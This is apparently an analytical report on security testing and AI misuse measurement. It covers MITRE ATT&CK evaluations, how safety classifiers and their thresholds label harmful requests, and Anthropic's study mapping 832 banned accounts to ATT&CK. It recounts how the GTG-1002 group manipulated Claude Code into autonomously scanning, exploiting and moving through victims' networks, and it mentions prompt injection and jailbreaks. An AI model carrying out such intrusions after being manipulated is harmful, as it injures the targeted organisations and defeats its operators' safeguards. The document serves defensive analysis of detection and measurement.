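The three companies gave nearly the same reasons for leaving. In Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) wrote that the company wanted to focus its resources on product innovation and its Secure Future Initiative. SentinelOne (2025) said it was putting its product and engineering staff first, and Palo Alto Networks said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing. All three also praised MITRE's programme.

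Clancy, who was in close contact with the three companies, agreed that the test took a lot of their time. He also admitted that MITRE tries to make each round harder and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A yearly forum in which vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed. A product manager at another security company, ManageEngine, cited the new alert counts and the addition of cloud systems as further difficulties.

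Others thought publicity had become the main purpose of the evaluations. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike and a former Microsoft researcher, called them "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on "PR wins, not real security improvements". CrowdStrike competes with the three companies that left. It took part in the 2025 round after missing the previous one.

Nobody outside the companies can tell which reason mattered most. A vendor that has already advertised 100 percent twice has little to gain from a harder test and could score lower, but this is also true of the vendors that stayed. Because of the withdrawals, buyers could not use the 2025 results to compare CrowdStrike's product with Microsoft's.

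### Changes to testing in 2026

MITRE changed its approach for the next round. In March 2026 it invited vendors to an information session in San Francisco. The event programme, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common scoring method would make it harder for each vendor to define 100 percent in its own way. MITRE had also said it would bring back the vendor forum.

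Field Effect announced on May 4 that it would take part in 2026. Its announcement repeated the 100 percent claim from 2024 and ended with MITRE's notice that results from a controlled test may not reflect performance elsewhere.

In September, the British testing company SE Labs announced a competing test called PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Broadcom, which owns Carbon Black, as participants. All five had taken part in MITRE's evaluations, CrowdStrike and Sophos as recently as 2025. Clancy welcomed the additional testing.

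SE Labs follows each attack from beginning to end and records how far the intruder gets. A product that notices an intruder but lets them reach other computers therefore gets a different result from one that stops them early. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, the company does not reveal which hacking groups it is imitating until testing ends, so vendors can't prepare for those groups in particular. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, expected in January 2027.

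## How policy categories become the labels of safety classifiers

A detection rule in a security product matches something specific, such as a command that clears a computer's logs. AI companies have the vaguer task of deciding whether a message counts as "fraud" or "hacking" under a written policy, and they mostly use classifiers to make the first decision.

### From a written rule to a blocked message

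Turning a rule into a detector takes five steps. Somebody defines a category, people label examples of it, and engineers train a classifier on the examples. Somebody then chooses the score at which a message counts as a violation, and the company decides what to do with those messages.

Meta publishes the category definitions for Llama Guard 4, a classifier that other companies can download. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists 14 categories. One of them, Non-Violent Crimes, ranges from fraud and theft to making drugs and hacking. Llama Guard is a language model that takes the list of categories as input along with each conversation. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, customers can rewrite the definitions. Two companies that use Llama Guard and report "non-violent crimes" may therefore be counting different things.

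The borders between some categories are vague from the start. Llama Guard's last category, Code Interpreter Abuse, covers attempts to misuse the tool a model uses to run code, for example to crash it or break out of it. When a user asked for an explanation in a thread titled *Description of S14*, Meta's staff gave the example of a script that sends phishing emails. Such a script also fits fraud, under Non-Violent Crimes, so two people labelling the same example could easily choose different categories. Llama Guard can assign several categories to one message, so the category totals can add up to more than the number of messages.

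The labelled examples matter as much as the definition, so a company can detect much more of the content a policy covers without changing the policy. OpenAI wrote sentence templates and filled the gap with either a group of people, such as "Latino", or an object, such as "black blanket", to produce hateful and harmless versions of the same sentence. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

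People also disagree about how to label individual examples. For AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, three people labelled each sample response and the majority label was used. A classifier trained on those majority labels gets the same training signal from a two-to-one vote as from a unanimous one.

Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning its own Claude models. A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message is flagged. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the score for an earlier Llama Guard is the probability that the classifier's answer begins with "unsafe", and a message is treated as unsafe if that probability is above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless messages.

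Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69 percent of unsafe English responses and wrongly flags 11 percent of safe ones, averaged over 13 categories of Meta's own test data. If 100 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, the classifier would flag 69 of those and 1,089 safe ones, so only 6 percent of its 1,158 flags would be correct. Llama Guard 3, which catches 65 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 14 percent of safe ones, would raise 1,451 flags. A company that upgraded would report a fifth fewer flags while catching slightly more misuse.

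The last step is to act on the classification. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic classifies cyber requests to decide whether its model Claude Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block them. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it widened for Fable 5 compared with earlier models. A higher number of blocked requests on Fable 5 would therefore not show that customers had become more malicious.

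OpenAI tells developers who use its moderation service to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. The service can flag even a refusal if it discusses the harmful act being refused. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters for Gemini are off by default in version 2.5 and later models. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says that Google returns no rating for a category if the developer leaves its filter off. The developer then has no ratings to count for that category.

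### Five sets of labels

The table compares five label sets as they stood in late 2026. AILuminate's labels are used to grade models, and the other four sets are used in working filters. The last column shows how each set would classify a request for a script that tries a list of stolen usernames and passwords on a website's login page. This request is hard to classify because a thief could use the script to break into accounts, while the website's security staff could use it to find customers who need a new password.

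| Label set | Categories | What receives the label | Fraud | Script that tests stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | The response to a single prompt | Nonviolent Crimes | Nonviolent Crimes |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | The last message in a conversation | Non-Violent Crimes | Non-Violent Crimes, perhaps also Code Interpreter Abuse |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13, in 6 groups | A text or image | No category of its own; closest is "illicit" | "Illicit" |
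| Google's adjustable filters | 5 | A prompt or response | No category of its own; closest is "dangerous" | "Dangerous" |
| Anthropic's cyber classifiers | 4 | A cybersecurity request | Out of scope | High-risk dual use |

AI Alliance lists the same twelve categories for AILuminate's current version, 1.1, as for the previous one. OpenAI's labels are more detailed for some harms than for others. They separate hateful messages from hateful messages that also threaten violence, but group shoplifting tips, scams and hacking under "illicit". A developer who relied only on these labels could report threats in some detail, but not how much fraud there was.

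Under most of these labels, how the password script is classified depends on a judgement about purpose. Under AILuminate's guidance, labellers should assume benign intent when a request is ambiguous, but should not accept a response that gives criminals more than common knowledge. One labeller might pass the script as a routine security check while another fails it. In Google's service, the built-in protection against cyberattacks, which developers cannot switch off, may block the request before the "dangerous" filter has any effect.

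Only Anthropic's categories mention the technique by name. They sort requests by how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing stolen passwords
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- Benign use, such as fixing a known flaw

Anthropic intends to block the first two on Fable 5. On its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, whether a request is blocked also depends on who makes it. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, said that verified defenders could apply to have the blocks on high-risk dual use lifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, replaced this single level of access with three. A testing firm in the middle tier is allowed to do authorised break-in tests, so it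 could probably get the password script, while an unverified customer making the same request would probably be blocked. If Anthropic verified thousands more firms, the number of blocked requests could fall even if people kept asking for the same things.

Anthropic classifies finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. The same request will therefore move from high-risk to low-risk as other companies' models improve. The definition guarantees this category drift, even if no one edits the policy. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works similarly. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

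### The same name for different things

Labels with the same name do not always cover the same content, even when one set is based on the other. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on categories based on those of MLCommons, and both lists include Specialized Advice. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark allows medical advice if the response includes a disclaimer, but Meta's wording for Llama Guard has no such exception. A response that explains a dosage and recommends seeing a doctor could therefore be acceptable under AILuminate but violate Llama Guard's category. Meta also has a separate category for false information about elections, while AILuminate puts election advice under Specialized Advice.

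An older version of Google's developer guide described hate speech as "rude, disrespectful, or profane" content, which would include ordinary swearing. The current guide counts content as hate speech only if it promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. The older guide defined *harassment* as "negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes". Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for cloud customers, uses exactly those words to define *hate speech*.

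Google's two developer guides also differ on the fifth adjustable filter. One lists jailbreaks, and the other lists election misinformation, which it describes as available only for some models and regions. The filters have no separate version numbers. Google doesn't change the filter for a released model but may change it for the next one, so a reader comparing "hate speech" figures from two years would need to know which Gemini model each figure came from.

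### AIR 2024 and its 314 categories

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents a taxonomy of 314 risk categories. Researchers from several American universities and two companies built it from eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They read every line, noted each risk that a policy named, and grouped the risks from the bottom up. They avoided using language models for this because the models might have added risks that the policies didn't name.

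| Level | Number of categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | System & Operational Risks |
| 2 | 16 | Operational Misuses |
| 3 | 45 | Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries |
| 4 | 314 | Advice on accounting |

Detailed categories preserve differences between company policies that a coarse scheme would hide. For instance, several companies restricted legal, medical and financial advice, but only Google's policy for its Gemma models mentioned accounting.

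The total of 314 categories makes the scheme look more varied than it is. The researchers created 72 of them by combining each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, and another 60 by combining three discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age. Together, these combinations make up 42 percent of the taxonomy. Adding one more protected characteristic would add three categories, even if no one had discovered a new kind of harm.

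The companies agreed on very little. The researchers grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets, and only four of the 45 level-3 categories appeared in all of them: harassment, unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data, and other unlawful activities. Two of the four concern privacy, and the last is a catch-all. Even on harassment, no company's policy named more than six of the 11 kinds listed in AIR 2024, which include threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing somebody's private details).

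The governments' policies had somewhat more in common. The text gives the number of level-3 categories shared by all three jurisdictions as seven but lists ten, perhaps because the researchers merged some of them in their chart.

The researchers also calculated how much of the taxonomy each company's policies covered. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI all exceeded 70 percent at level 3. As with ATT&CK coverage, a high figure is weak evidence of protection, because a company can forbid something and never look for it. The researchers warned against reading the percentages as a measure of effort. They added that wider coverage is not always desirable, because banning some of the risks named in Chinese companies' policies, such as "subverting state power", amounts to censorship.

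AIR 2024 is now mainly a historical record. The researchers wrote it before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order in their sample. OpenAI had already revised its policy once during the period they studied, dropping its categories for military use and depictions of violence.

The classifiers described above have stayed coarse, and one likely reason is the extra work that finer categories would require. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 categories. At that rate, AIR 2024's 314 categories would require 314,000 prompts, and people would have to define hundreds more boundaries between categories before they could label the responses.

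*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 categories of harmful content with a separate list of attacks on AI systems. The attack list resembles ATT&CK, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It places each technique under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. This makes totals easier to add up but hides some of what an attacker achieved. Chang and colleagues also compared their framework with existing ones on seven criteria, and only theirs met all seven. Cisco sells security products and chose the criteria itself, so the comparison is weak evidence that its framework is better.

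### Testing a classifier on somebody else's labels

Because the definitions differ, a classifier can do badly in a test without making any mistakes by its own rules. Under OpenAI's guide, hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, is harassment and not hate. If a tester used data labelled under Google's old definition, a rude remark about chess players would be labelled hate speech, and OpenAI's classifier would appear to have missed it. Meta left competitors out of its published results because, it said, their models typically do not follow the policy on which it trained Llama Guard.

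Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, compared classifiers built on different policies. Their system has three language-model agents. One assesses what the user is trying to do, another assesses whether the response could cause harm, and a third resolves their disagreements. They tested the system against existing tools in 18 dataset settings covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, phishing, cyber abuse and harmful content.

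The new system averaged an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the strongest existing tools. The F1 score combines the share of misuse a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The 0.90 combines results from different tools, because the researchers did not compare their system with the same ones for every threat. Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and WildGuard were used only in the tests of harmful content. The new system also had the advantage of written safety criteria, which Thota and colleagues gave it for each type of threat, while the ready-made classifiers had learned their categories beforehand. Some of the gap may therefore come from definitions that fitted the data better, and the averages do not show how much.

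The comparison with a single language model that reasons step by step is probably better evidence about detection, since that model does not depend on another company's moderation labels. The three-agent system had an average F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the single model. It also wrongly flagged about 6 percent of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 12 percent for the single model.

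A tester can separate bad detection from mismatched definitions by rechecking the misses against the classifier's own policy. Suppose a dataset labels 100 responses harmful and a classifier flags 70 of them. A reviewer rereads the other 30 and finds that the classifier's policy allows 18, so only 12 are detection failures. If the 70 flagged responses all break the policy, the classifier caught 70 of 82 violations, or 85 percent. The original 70 percent is still useful to a customer who cares about the dataset's definition of harm, but it is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects violations of its own policy.

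Mismatches can occur within a single scheme too. AILuminate files each response under the category of the prompt that produced it. If a prompt about defamation leads a model to explain how to commit a theft, the response counts against the model's defamation grade. The overall grade is unaffected, since the response is unacceptable either way, but a reader of the detailed grades would look for the problem in the wrong category.

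### Labels on messages and labels on accounts

Many safety labels apply to single messages, but the harm may appear only across a longer series of messages. MLCommons limits each test in its AILuminate benchmark to one prompt and one response, and leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. Llama Guard 4 can use earlier messages as context but classifies only the last one.

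Thota and colleagues argue that a message can be misleading on its own, even when the classifier reads it correctly. A request for a phishing email to train employees may look legitimate, yet the email might work on a real victim. An explanation of how a piece of malware works may look dangerous unless it is clear that the user is analysing an infection. Reading the request and the response together helps in both cases.

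Some misuse can't be recognized from a single message, however well a classifier is trained. Suppose a fraudster's account contains a copy of a bank's login page, a password stealer and forty ordinary-looking emails. A person who reviewed the whole account would have little doubt about the emails' purpose, but a classifier that receives one email at a time lacks that evidence. If its threshold were lowered enough to flag those emails, it would also flag emails written by the bank's own marketing department.

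The two kinds of label can rank customers in opposite orders. A student doing security homework might set off a classifier thirty times in an evening, while the fraudster sets it off once, with the password stealer. Counting flagged messages makes the student look thirty times as bad, but counting accounts with at least one flag treats the two as equal. Only a review of both accounts would clear the student.

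Turning message labels into account labels requires another rule, such as one that sets how many flags in a given period lead to a review. OpenAI suggests that developers might act against accounts that submit flagged content, but leaves each developer to set the rule. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review, so its results also depend on which accounts its reviewers have time to examine.

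Account labels also require a stored history. Anthropic generally requires customers in its verification programme to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for cyber misuse, though it exempts some organisations. A company that stores no messages can label each one as it arrives, but it can't look for patterns across them later. If two companies have equally good classifiers, the one that keeps records longer will probably find more misuse.

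## Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study that labelled whole accounts instead of single messages. Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK to describe what people had done with Claude on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. The American telecoms company Verizon also published some of the results in its annual data breach report. Its figures may differ slightly from the study's because Verizon received 11 months of data and the study covers 12.

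### From an account to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to version 18 of ATT&CK. MITRE released that version in October 2025, about seven months after the study period began, so the team must have labelled the early accounts retrospectively or relabelled them. Using one version for the whole year meant that changes in ATT&CK could not distort comparisons between the first and second halves of the year.

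The team recorded 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 different entries, with a median of 16 techniques per account. The mean is 16.7 observations per account (13,873 divided by 832), close to that median, so an observation is probably one technique recorded once for one account. If so, the bank fraudster's forty lure emails would add one observation for phishing, the same as forty thousand would. Guru and colleagues also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, so the fraudster might count as two actors because he held two accounts.

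The 482 entries include sub-techniques, although the study sometimes calls them all techniques. Even version 19 of ATT&CK had only 222 techniques for enterprise networks, so dividing 482 by that number would give a coverage of more than 200 percent. About 1 percent of the observations came from MITRE's separate catalogue for mobile phones.

Anthropic has not published how many accounts it banned for cyber misuse in that year, so outsiders can't tell whether the 832 are most of them or a small fraction. The mapping required detailed records, and heavy users leave more detail than someone who tries one forbidden request and gives up. The median of 16 techniques is therefore probably too high for banned accounts in general.

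Guru and colleagues published no error rate for the labels and did not say whether people or a model assigned them. A common check is inter-coder agreement, in which two people label the same accounts separately and the researchers report how often the two labelers agree, corrected for chance. This check would help here because security vendors often label the same threat differently, as Virkud and colleagues found.

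At least one labelling decision must have been a matter of judgement. Version 18 of ATT&CK already had an entry called Artificial Intelligence for attackers who obtain AI tools, and all 832 customers had obtained one. The most common technique in the study applied to only 69 percent of accounts, so the team evidently did not give every account the AI label. This was sensible, since a label that fits every account does not help distinguish between them. But a competitor that applied it would report a different top technique for the same accounts, and a median of perhaps 17 techniques per account.

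### Writing an attack and carrying it out

The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 of the 832 accounts used. Of those, 560 were writing malware.

| ATT&CK entry | What it covers | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities | Making malware and other tools for an attack | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Disguising code so that security products don't recognise it | 64.7% |
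| Data from Local System | Collecting files from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Process Injection | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement (a tactic) | Moving from one computer in a network to others | 6.5% |

A company that sells endpoint protection would see almost the reverse. Its products barely cover Develop Capabilities, which is part of Resource Development, the tactic for preparing an attack, because attackers do that work on their own computers. The products do try to detect movement between computers in a customer's network. If an intruder wrote a tool with Claude's help and then used it without Claude, Anthropic would record the malware and the endpoint company would record the break-in. Neither company's percentages describe how attackers behave in general.

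The same label can also mean different things to the two companies. Guru and colleagues gave the Process Injection label to people who used Claude to write code for injecting into another program. The 30.3 percent therefore covers these customers whether or not they injected code into a victim's computer, and some of them may never have run the code.

An analyst can assign several labels to one piece of malware. If a customer writes a program that disguises itself, switches off the antivirus software and copies the victim's documents, an analyst could record Develop Capabilities, Obfuscated Files or Information, Impair Defenses and Data from Local System, which are the four most common techniques in the study. Many of the 13,873 observations may describe features of programs rather than separate steps in an attack.

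Whether one counts accounts or observations also affects how rare the later stages of an attack appear. Guru and colleagues report that Lateral Movement occurred in 6.5 percent of accounts but made up only 0.7 percent of observations.

### Defense Evasion after the split

Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, appearing in 84.4 percent of accounts. MITRE had split it into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, five weeks before the study came out on June 3, 2026. A reader who wants to compare the study with later work therefore has to estimate how many accounts belong under each new tactic.

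MITRE moved the two most common Defense Evasion techniques to different tactics. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid by Rees that reproduces version 20, lists Obfuscated Files or Information under Stealth with its old identifier, T1027. MITRE retired Impair Defenses (T1562) and moved its contents to Defense Impairment.

The published shares set a minimum for each new tactic. At least 64.7 percent of accounts belong under Stealth because they used T1027, and at least 54.9 percent belong under Defense Impairment because they used T1562. Together, these shares come to 119.6 percent. Everybody who used either technique is among the 84.4 percent who used Defense Evasion, so some accounts must have used both:

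64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4 = 35.2 percent

That is about 293 of the 832 accounts. (Guru and colleagues give the share for T1562 as 54.8 percent in one place, which would make the result 35.1.)

| New tactic | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 64.7% | 84.4% |
| Defense Impairment | 54.9% | 84.4% |
| Both | 35.2% | 84.4% |

The highest shares are based on the assumption that the new tactics contain only behaviour that Defense Evasion used to cover. They are high because an account could have used any of the other techniques as well. Guru and colleagues observed 25 of the 47 enterprise techniques that MITRE had listed under Defense Evasion. The 30.3 percent figure for Process Injection, which is now also under Stealth, doesn't narrow the range, because all of those accounts may have used T1027 too. A few accounts might not move to a new tactic, because MITRE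 split Defense Evasion only in the enterprise catalogue and the study also counted seven evasion techniques for phones.

Suppose Anthropic repeats the study with version 20 and finds Stealth in 75 percent of accounts. That would look like a fall from the old 84.4 percent, but the true share for Stealth in the first study could have been 65 percent, in which case Stealth rose. Anthropic could find the true share by relabelling the 832 accounts from its own records. Outsiders can't, because they have the total for each technique but don't know which techniques occurred in the same account.

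### Adding up a risk score

The risk score that Guru and colleagues gave each account, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, reflects how clearly the customer intends harm, how skilled they are, what investigators know about them from other sources, and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, reflects how much the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Interfaces that can automate actions, such as the coding agent Claude Code, earn the most.
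- Impact, up to 30 points, reflects the actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and they describe two cases that multiplication would miss. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working worm. In the other, someone with obvious criminal intent writes malware that has no known victims yet.

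The table shows invented points for these two cases and for a third, a criminal who is moderately worrying in every respect. The last column shows the product of the three parts, each taken as a fraction of its maximum, with the result scaled to 100.

| Case | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental worm | 0 | 30 | 18 | 48 | 0 |
| Malware without a known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
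| Moderate in every respect | 21 | 21 | 18 | 60 | 22 |

Addition keeps the first two cases in view, as an investigator choosing the next account to examine would want, but it gives very different cases similar scores. The malware author with no known victim scores only four points below the criminal who has done some damage, and an account can reach 70 with no points for impact. The person who made a worm by accident scores above the study's actual average of 46.8. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict success.

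The number of techniques a customer used was a poor guide to their score, with a correlation of 0.27 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Technical skill was also a poor guide, with a correlation of 0.28 after the team removed skill from the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the number of techniques also differed little by skill, averaging about 16 among the least skilled customers and about 20 among the most skilled. However, Claude judged skill from customers' prompts and use of tools, and a skilled person who leaves the difficult work to a model may write very simple prompts.

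Lateral Movement was the best predictor of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall average. But the study describes lateral movement, password dumping and web shells (scripts that let an attacker control a web server) as carrying the highest risk weight in its scoring. If those weights are used to calculate an account's score, the scoring rules partly explain the finding.

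Guru and colleagues checked whether technical skill introduced this sort of circularity. When they removed skill from the score, the ranking of all 832 accounts hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. They report no similar check for the weights on techniques.

### The rise in higher-risk accounts

By this score, 33.5 percent of accounts were medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but concede that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at detecting intruders inside networks, for example, it would ban more of their accounts even if the number of intruders had not changed.

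Another possible explanation is the scoring itself. The vulnerability part gives points for what the model could do, so an identical request may score higher when sent to a more capable model. The effect could be large because the line between low and medium risk falls near the middle of the accounts' scores, with 66.5 percent of accounts below it in the first half of the year and 43.9 percent in the second.

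A modest general increase in scores could produce most of the reported rise. As a hypothetical example, suppose the scores in the first half are spread evenly from 30 to 60 and medium risk starts at 50, so a third of accounts qualify. If a better model then adds seven points to every account's score, the scores run from 37 to 67 and 57 percent qualify, even though users' requests haven't changed. The real distribution may look quite different.

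A shift towards Claude Code is a less likely cause of the rise in scores, although use of Claude Code adds more points than use of the chat website. Over the year, 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, and among accounts that used only one kind of interface, risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable across interfaces.

The technique labels give some support to Anthropic's reading, since they don't depend on the points. Between the two halves, Account Discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system the attacker has entered) rose by 8.9 percent and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2 percent, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12 percent and Phishing by 8.6 percent. One would expect these changes if people were using Claude less for preparation and more for the break-in itself.

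These changes are small compared with a 1.7-fold increase in higher-risk accounts, though. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and Guru and colleagues write that the most common techniques and the low share of late-stage tactics were broadly stable. So there was probably some shift towards riskier work, but its size is very uncertain. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by recalculating the scores with the points for model capability held constant, much as it recalculated them without technical skill.

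The study also claims that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. Its only evidence is percentages for the two halves of the year, and percentages of a selected sample can't show that the number of people grew.

A repeat of the study would be hard to compare with this one because Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to look for the techniques that were associated with high scores. It will probably catch more high-risk accounts next time, whether or not there are more of them.

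### The spies with an ordinary profile

One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, reached the maximum of 100. In November 2025, Anthropic described the group's state-sponsored spying campaign. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and connected such tools to the model so it could operate them.

People set the direction, and the model did most of the work. It scanned services open to the internet and chose what to probe next without waiting for instructions. It used a flaw in a public web server to send commands into a victim's internal cloud network, where it collected keys and access tokens and used them to reach other systems. It adapted to unexpected systems and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final download.

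GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK missed what made the group dangerous, because it had no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack and carries them out by itself.

ATT&CK records what happened on the victim's network, but not who or what gave each command. Suppose two intruders use the same 30 techniques. One spends a month inside a single company, typing every command himself, while the other has agents run the same steps unattended against twenty companies at once. ATT&CK gives both intruders the same 30 labels.

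But the comparison with medium-risk accounts understates how useful ATT&CK was. The number of techniques an account used measures variety, and MITRE never offered it as a measure of danger. The kinds of technique did distinguish GTG-1002 somewhat. The group moved between systems using SSH, a common way of controlling another computer remotely, and fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for remote services of that type.

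It is also unclear how much of the group's score came from its use of agents. Guru and colleagues attribute the score of 100 to how the group orchestrated its attack, but none of its three parts gives points specifically for orchestration. GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, so it would have scored high on intent and impact even if people had typed all the commands. It would also have earned points for using Claude Code, as four-fifths of the accounts in the study did.

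### Looking for behaviour outside the catalogue

All 13,873 observations matched an entry in ATT&CK. This could mean that the catalogue covers nearly everything attackers do with Claude, but it could also result from the method. The team extracted tactics, techniques and procedures, which are ATT&CK's own terms, from each summary and then matched them to entries. Someone who reads a summary for techniques will write down "stole passwords" and "copied files", but may pass over "worked through the night without instructions" because it isn't a technique.

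The choice of accounts made behaviour that doesn't fit ATT&CK even less likely to appear. Most of the accounts the team left out probably just had thin records, but it might also have left out an account with detailed records of something ATT&CK doesn't cover. The published results have no category for behaviour that matched nothing.

So the mapping alone could not have revealed the gap. Anthropic noticed it because investigators had already studied GTG-1002 closely and because a separate score ranked the group far above accounts with similar labels. If another group had done something equally new but no investigator had examined it in depth, it would have looked like any other account with 16 or 30 techniques.

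A different procedure could test how complete ATT&CK is. One person would read an account's activity without referring to ATT&CK and list every behaviour that seems to matter. A second person would then try to match each behaviour to an ATT&CK entry and put the rest in a residual category. If 16 of 20 behaviours matched, the residual share would be 20 percent. Many similar behaviours in the residual category would suggest a missing entry. AIR 2024 uses a similar bottom-up approach. This procedure takes longer, and Anthropic might have had to limit it to a sample of the 832 accounts.

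### New entries for AI in ATT&CK

Microsoft, working with OpenAI, had already published a set of "LLM-themed" techniques in February 2024, alongside cases in which state-backed hackers had used language models. The techniques included LLM-informed reconnaissance, which meant asking a model about targets and their technology, and LLM-enhanced scripting. Most were familiar activities done with a language model's help. None involved a model running an attack by itself, which was not yet a practical concern.

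MITRE has adopted this approach only in part. *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes what version 19 added in April 2026. One new technique, Query Public AI Services, covers attackers who use a chatbot to research their targets, and its entry cites Microsoft's 2024 article. Another, Generate Content, covers phishing lures, fake job advertisements, cloned voices and similar material. It applies whether people make the content by hand, buy it or produce it with AI, so one can't tell from the label alone whether AI was involved.

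Both entries would change the results of Anthropic's study. Version 18 had no Generate Content technique, so an analyst would probably have labelled the bank fraudster's emails as phishing. Under version 19, the same emails could also count as Generate Content. If many accounts gained a label this way, the median would rise above 16 without any change in what people did. Malicious code stays under Develop Capabilities because the entry for Generate Content excludes it.

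Version 20 followed in October. MITRE announced that the new version included "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. Rees marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new entries under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. A third new entry, Anti-Automation Evasion, is under Stealth and, judging by its name, covers ways to get past checks meant to stop automated tools.

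The prompt injection entries concern attacks on AI systems, which ATLAS already covered. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes the direct form, in which the attacker gives the malicious prompt to the model. MITRE's *Indirect* describes the indirect form, in which the attacker puts the prompt in material the model will read, such as a web page or a database.

These entries do not fill the gap that Anthropic described. GTG-1002 had to manipulate Claude into taking part, so an analyst using version 20 might add Direct Prompt Injection to the group's profile and raise its total from 30 to 31. The extra label would record how the group got the model to cooperate, but the model's actions over the following hours would still appear as the same 30 techniques.

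ATT&CK now records some attacks of this kind as campaigns. According to Hermes Codex, a personal website on security, version 19 lists GTG-1002's operation as campaign C0062, and version 20 added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These entries mention that AI was involved, but an analyst can't use them to count how many of the 832 accounts let an agent run the attack, because each one describes a single operation and can't be applied as a label to others.

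MITRE has a reasonable argument for leaving agents out of ATT&CK's techniques, which is that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's goal. A security team has to change stolen passwords whether a person or an agent took them, and much of what would detect or stop a human intruder also works against an agent. Under MITRE's tests for new techniques, an agent that does familiar things faster may not need its own entry.

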